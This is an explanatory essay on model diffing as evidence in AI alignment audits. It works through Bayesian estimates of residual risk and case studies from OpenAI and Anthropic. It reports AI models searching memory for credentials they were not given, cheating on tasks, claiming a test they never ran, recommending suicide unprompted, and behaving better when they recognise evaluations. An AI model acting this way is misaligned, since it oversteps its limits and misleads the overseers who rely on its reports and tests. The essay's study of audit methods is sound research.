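The first premise is an absolute claim. It implies that the earlier model had no serious hazards, so it is as hard to support as any other claim that something is absent. The second premise is a no-change claim, limited to harmful changes. Model diffing provides evidence only for the second premise.

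### How much doubt a clean diff removes

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the earlier model has a hazard nobody has found, and a 10 percent chance that training added one. The diff misses 20 percent of added hazards and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, Bayes's theorem gives

Pr(hazard added | clean diff) = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.022

so about 2 percent doubt remains about the addition. If the two doubts are independent, the chance that the new model has a hazard from either source is 1 − 0.95 × 0.978, or about 7 percent. Without the diff, it would have been 14.5 percent. Most of the remaining doubt concerns the earlier model. A perfect diff would reduce the total only to 5 percent, while halving the doubt about the earlier model would reduce it to 4.6 percent.

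In practice, a diff nearly always finds some changes, so a "clean" result usually means that someone judged those changes harmless. If reviewers wrongly dismiss a quarter of the hazards that the diff finds, the overall miss rate rises from 20 to 40 percent, and the probability that a hazard was added despite the clean result doubles to about 4 percent.

Developers sometimes discover faults in models they already use. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request and used for internal evaluations. The model sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. The researchers had not known about this fault, and they noticed that fine-tuning on harmless text written by people made it worse. If fine-tuning had not changed the fault, a diff would not have revealed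 it.

Anthropic used an argument of this form in July 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company had assessed another model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows "no new concerning alignment properties". By September, the premise about Fable 5 looked weaker. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The difference between Opus 5 and Fable 5 had not changed, but any verdict on Opus 5 that relied on the earlier rating had lost some of its support.

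Anthropic also relied on a third premise, that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Some such premise is necessary because a more capable model can do more damage with the same tendencies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model as the best-aligned the company had trained by essentially all available measures, yet rates its overall risk from misalignment as higher than that of previous models. Its misaligned actions were rare, but its skills made them more dangerous.

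The second premise is strongest when two products use identical weights. Anthropic inferred that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The complete systems can still behave differently. For example, when a safety classifier stops Fable 5.1, another model may take over the conversation, and Anthropic found that this made behaviour slightly worse on several measures.

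Developers can also support a verdict in other ways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four grounds for thinking its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One is experience with earlier models. Two others are what happened when researchers deliberately designed training to produce misalignment, and how likely the actual training was to produce it. These bear on the 10 percent in the example. The fourth is an assessment of the models themselves, which does not depend on an earlier model.

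### Accumulation over releases

Each new release can become the trusted model for the next one. If ten releases in a row each leave 2.2 percent doubt about what training added, and these doubts are independent, the total is

1 − 0.978¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

Every diff was clean, but there is now a 20 percent chance that at least one release added a hazard. With the original 5 percent, the total is about 24 percent. The risks from the releases may be correlated, for example if the same training method either adds a particular hazard every time or never does. The ten releases could then add as little as 2 percent in total.

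An auditor could also compare the tenth release directly with the original model. If this comparison misses 20 percent of hazards, independently of the ten earlier diffs, the doubt from the ten releases falls to about 5 percent. However, comparisons that use the same method probably miss many of the same hazards. The original model and the tenth release also differ more than successive releases do, so assuming that they share coordinates is less safe.

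Small changes can add up over many releases even if every diff detects them. If a representation grows 10 percent stronger with each release and auditors investigate only increases above 15 percent, they will never investigate it, even though it is 2.6 times as strong after ten releases. Broad risk categories can hide a similar trend. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. Nearly three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

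One remedy is to require a full assessment once enough changes have built up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 quotes such a rule for dangerous capabilities. The rule required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than its predecessor. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure how much these improvements mattered. A similar rule could apply to model diffs. In the example, a full audit after every five releases would keep the added doubt to about 10 percent, if each audit restored the original level of confidence.

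### Old features in new uses

Training can make a model dangerous without giving it any new features. It may make an old feature more active, activate it on different inputs, or change what it does to the model's behaviour. As a rough approximation, suppose that a latent contributes c = zw to some behaviour, where z is its activation and w is its effect per unit of activation. The change in its contribution is then

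Δc = Δz·w + z·Δw + Δz·Δw

A search for exclusive latents can miss all three terms because both models have the latent. Ranking latents by how much their activation rose can reveal the first term but not the second, which may account for the whole change.

For example, suppose a latent for insecure code has an activation of 2 both before and after training. Before training, each unit of activation lowers the model's tendency to write such code by 1, and afterwards each unit raises it by 1. The latent's contribution changes from −2 to +2, although its activation stays the same. An auditor would have to steer both models to discover this.

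### The persona-features study

OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment provides a clear example of an old feature becoming more active. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or bad advice on a subject such as health, law or car maintenance. The resulting models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, one suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

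To find out what had changed inside the model, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its original training. They applied the same SAE to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They compared each latent's average activation in the two models on 44 prompts that could bring out misaligned answers, and kept the 1,000 latents that had increased most. They then steered with each of these and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly, limiting the steering strength so that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent.

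The strongest latent was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that give the model a character to play. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made such answers less common. The increase in its activation also distinguished all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

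The latent became more active after fine-tuning, which is a difference of degree. Steering in both directions makes this finding unusually well supported. Wang and colleagues go on to make an absolute claim when they interpret the latent as a simulated character with consistent traits. They propose, as a plausible explanation, that GPT-4o learned various characters from its original training text and that fine-tuning amplified the bad ones. The latent's response to villains in ordinary text supports this explanation.

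The choice of SAE also favoured this explanation, because an SAE trained before fine-tuning can describe the fine-tuned model only with latents it already has. If fine-tuning had also created a new direction, much of it would have ended up in the reconstruction error and been missed by a ranking of latents. The study is therefore good evidence that old features mattered, but weaker evidence that no new ones did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer fine-tuning might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

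They also propose using such latents as an early warning. The toxic persona latent became more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, although those models still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. The rise at 5 percent is a good reason to test a model further, but does not show that the model is misaligned.

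Wang and colleagues point out that this audit was easy in several ways. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that produced it, and studied brief, narrow fine-tuning. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three latents for sarcasm were still among the top 100. An auditor could therefore have found them without the test prompts, but would have needed to recognise which of the 100 mattered.

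*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) refines the comparison so that changes caused only by the subject of the fine-tuning data cancel out. It selects the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each subject area. The researchers then choose among these by hand, prioritizing latents whose descriptions mention themes such as toxic content, manipulation or refusal. This makes the list more relevant to known risks, but it could omit a harmful change with an innocent-looking description.

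### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The Sonnet 4.5 audit of September 2025 is a real case of an auditor reporting that a representation of being tested grew during training. Anthropic believed it was the first pre-release audit of a leading language model's internals. The researchers trained one SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot (a saved copy of the model) from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, then used it to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model.

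Latents were ranked by how much their average activation had increased on several sets of prompts. One set consisted of "honeypots", invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. A latent for fake or suspicious content rose most on these. It also ranked first on a test of research sabotage, third on one about financial crimes and fifth on one about blackmail. Latents for fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety also rose on some of the tests. Activations hardly changed on ordinary documents.

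The final model also said more often that it was in a test, and saying so could have been enough to activate these latents. But on the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so the model's own words can't explain the activations there. Logit-difference amplification also made the model mention testing more often, which supports the same conclusion.

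So far, the finding is a difference of degree in a few latents. Calling it growing "evaluation awareness" assumes that a latent for fake content helps the model judge its own situation. Anthropic interpreted the finding to mean that the model may have been able to recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that this recognition later became more prominent. It did not claim that the ability was new.

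To see whether the recognition affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 directions: the four latents above, six related ones, and four obtained by subtracting activations on contrasting prompts, such as a fictional scenario and a real one. Without suppression, the model mentioned testing in over 80 percent of 100 honeypots and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention testing less often, and suppressing some also made it misbehave, in up to 8 or 9 percent of cases.

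As a control, they suppressed ten random latents at the same strength as the selected ones. This caused no misbehaviour and reduced mentions of testing less than suppressing the selected latents did. The control is a fair comparison for the ten selected latents, but less fair for the other four directions, whose lengths varied. The effect of suppression also depended on the test. Misbehaviour rose to a few percent on research sabotage but stayed at zero on financial crimes.

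Anthropic repeated the experiment on the earlier snapshot, which was more sensitive. In some cases, its rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots exceeded that of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, at about 11 percent. The final model's rate never did. This supports Anthropic's conclusion that recognising tests explains some, but not all, of the improvement during training.

The researchers also ran the earlier snapshot on each honeypot ten times without steering to check the latents' role in ordinary behaviour. Among runs in which the model did not mention testing, the four latents predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, so they explain little of why the model misbehaved in one run and not another.

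In its audit, Anthropic moved from claims about what changed to claims about the model itself in two places. It called the results "positive signs" that the model is "genuinely fairly aligned", based on the model's behavior under suppression. It also found no sign of sophisticated strategic deception, partly because no latents for deception or secrecy appeared among those that changed. The second inference is weak, because a deception latent that was already strong in the early snapshot would not appear in a ranking of changes. Anthropic described these experiments as "far from airtight".

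The researchers used the diff to decide what to investigate, and then investigated the final model directly, so the release decision did not depend on the earlier snapshot being acceptable. That snapshot sometimes misbehaved in the tests, and nobody proposed to release it.

### Transgressive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

Early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally took drastic steps to finish a task, such as searching a computer's memory for login credentials they had not been given. To find out whether post-training had caused this, Anthropic collected transcripts of the behaviour, cut each one off just before the harmful action, and had both the base model and the post-trained model continue from there.

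The post-trained model cheated on tasks and exceeded its instructions more often than the base model, but was modestly less likely to deceive, conceal or destroy things. These are differences of degree in behaviour, and they could be established without a dictionary. They are hard to interpret as facts about the base model, because it does not naturally act as an assistant. The transcripts may also have contained subtle misbehaviour before the point where they were cut off, which would have encouraged the base model to continue misbehaving.

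The researchers then tried, mostly without success, to explain the changes with latents from a single SAE, trained on a snapshot from about two-thirds of the way through post-training. The effects of individual latents often changed during post-training, so a rise or fall in activation did not have a fixed meaning. A latent's effect when used for steering also had no clear relationship to how much its activation had changed. This is strong evidence that changes in w can matter in practice. A simple search of the training data for key phrases and commands was sometimes more informative, because it found examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

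Even whether amplifying a latent increased or reduced bad behaviour depended on how strongly the researchers steered. In the credentials episode, suppressing a latent for unsafe and risky code made the model work on the task by ordinary means. Moderately amplifying it also reduced the search for credentials, because the model more often recognised the danger and refused. With some other latents, moderate amplification increased bad behaviour and stronger amplification led to refusals. An auditor who sees only that such a latent became more active cannot tell whether the model became more reckless or more careful.

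Anthropic nevertheless reached the absolute verdict that catastrophic risk from the model was low. It based this verdict on a much wider assessment, which included behavioural tests and monitoring of the model's use inside the company. The comparison with the base model helped explain one kind of misbehaviour but did not establish that the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Model diffing in later system cards

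Anthropic still used the Sonnet 4.5 method in early 2026. For its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, researchers compared several post-training checkpoints and inspected the latents that had changed most. They reported no "particularly concerning patterns". Latents for factual accuracy and uncertainty had risen on tests of honesty, as intended. A latent for spiritual and metaphysical content had also risen across many kinds of test, but they did not explain why. The verdict is therefore partly a judgement about which changes matter, and it covers only the latents that changed most.

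By September 2026, the section on internals for Mythos 5.1 no longer included a diff between snapshots. It relied on natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An AI investigator applied them to transcripts that monitoring had flagged and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. In one case, the model wrote that it had tested a computer game, but the descriptions of its activations indicated that it was inventing the test.

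These are absolute claims about one model, but Anthropic's reassurance was partly comparative. It concluded that the problems were consistent with those in earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment. That consistency is reassuring only if the earlier models were acceptable.

The November 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.2 also compared models by scoring transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an AI judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, an effect that the suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 had tried to measure.

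The comparison also requires a measurement that is equally sensitive in every model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build each autoencoder from copies of the model it describes, so each model has a different autoencoder, and a better one could detect more awareness even if the amount had not changed. If the Mythos 5.2 scores came from autoencoders like these, part of the rise from 36 to 43 percent could come from differences between the autoencoders.

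Anthropic also still compares new models with earlier ones in its formal risk process. The policy that applied to Mythos Preview requires the company to explain how a significantly more capable model changes the analysis in its previous risk report. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accordingly lists the relevant section for the November models as an "Alignment Risk Update as a Delta". Such an update can include any kind of evidence, but it still depends on the earlier report being right.

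### Wording a differential finding

A report on a difference should let readers see which models the auditor compared, on what inputs, with what method and dictionary, and after which checks. The following wording does this for an invented audit:

The auditors trained one sparse autoencoder on layer 20 of the March release and ranked its latents by how much their average activation changed between that release and the June candidate. The autoencoder reconstructed both models' activations about equally well. Latent 4,052, which the auditors labelled "artificial scenario" based on the texts that activate it most, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 on 500 prompts describing artificial scenarios and changed by less than 0.1 on 500 ordinary prompts. A matching latent also rose in four of five autoencoders trained from other seeds. In a control model with the same amount of harmless fine-tuning, latent 4,052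 rose by only 0.1. Suppressing it reduced the share of replies mentioning testing from 60 to 35 percent in the June candidate and from 40 to 30 percent in the March release. Suppressing 20 random latents at the same strength had smaller effects in both models. Comparing the models this way cannot detect hazards they share, and the auditors did not measure how often it misses new ones.

An overstated report of the same audit might read:

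> The June model has learned to recognise when it is being tested, and steering confirms this. The audit found no dangerous changes, so the model is safe to release.

"Has learned" presents a rise from 0.8 to 1.4 as something new, although the latent was already active in March and suppressing it already had an effect. "Recognise when it is being tested" is a stronger claim than the latent's label supports, because the label describes the content of prompts. Finding no dangerous changes is weak evidence without knowing how often the method misses them, and "safe to release" also assumes that the March release was safe. Realists and instrumentalists about features could both accept the first version, since it reports what the latent did and treats its name as a label. Both would need more evidence about the June model itself before accepting the second.
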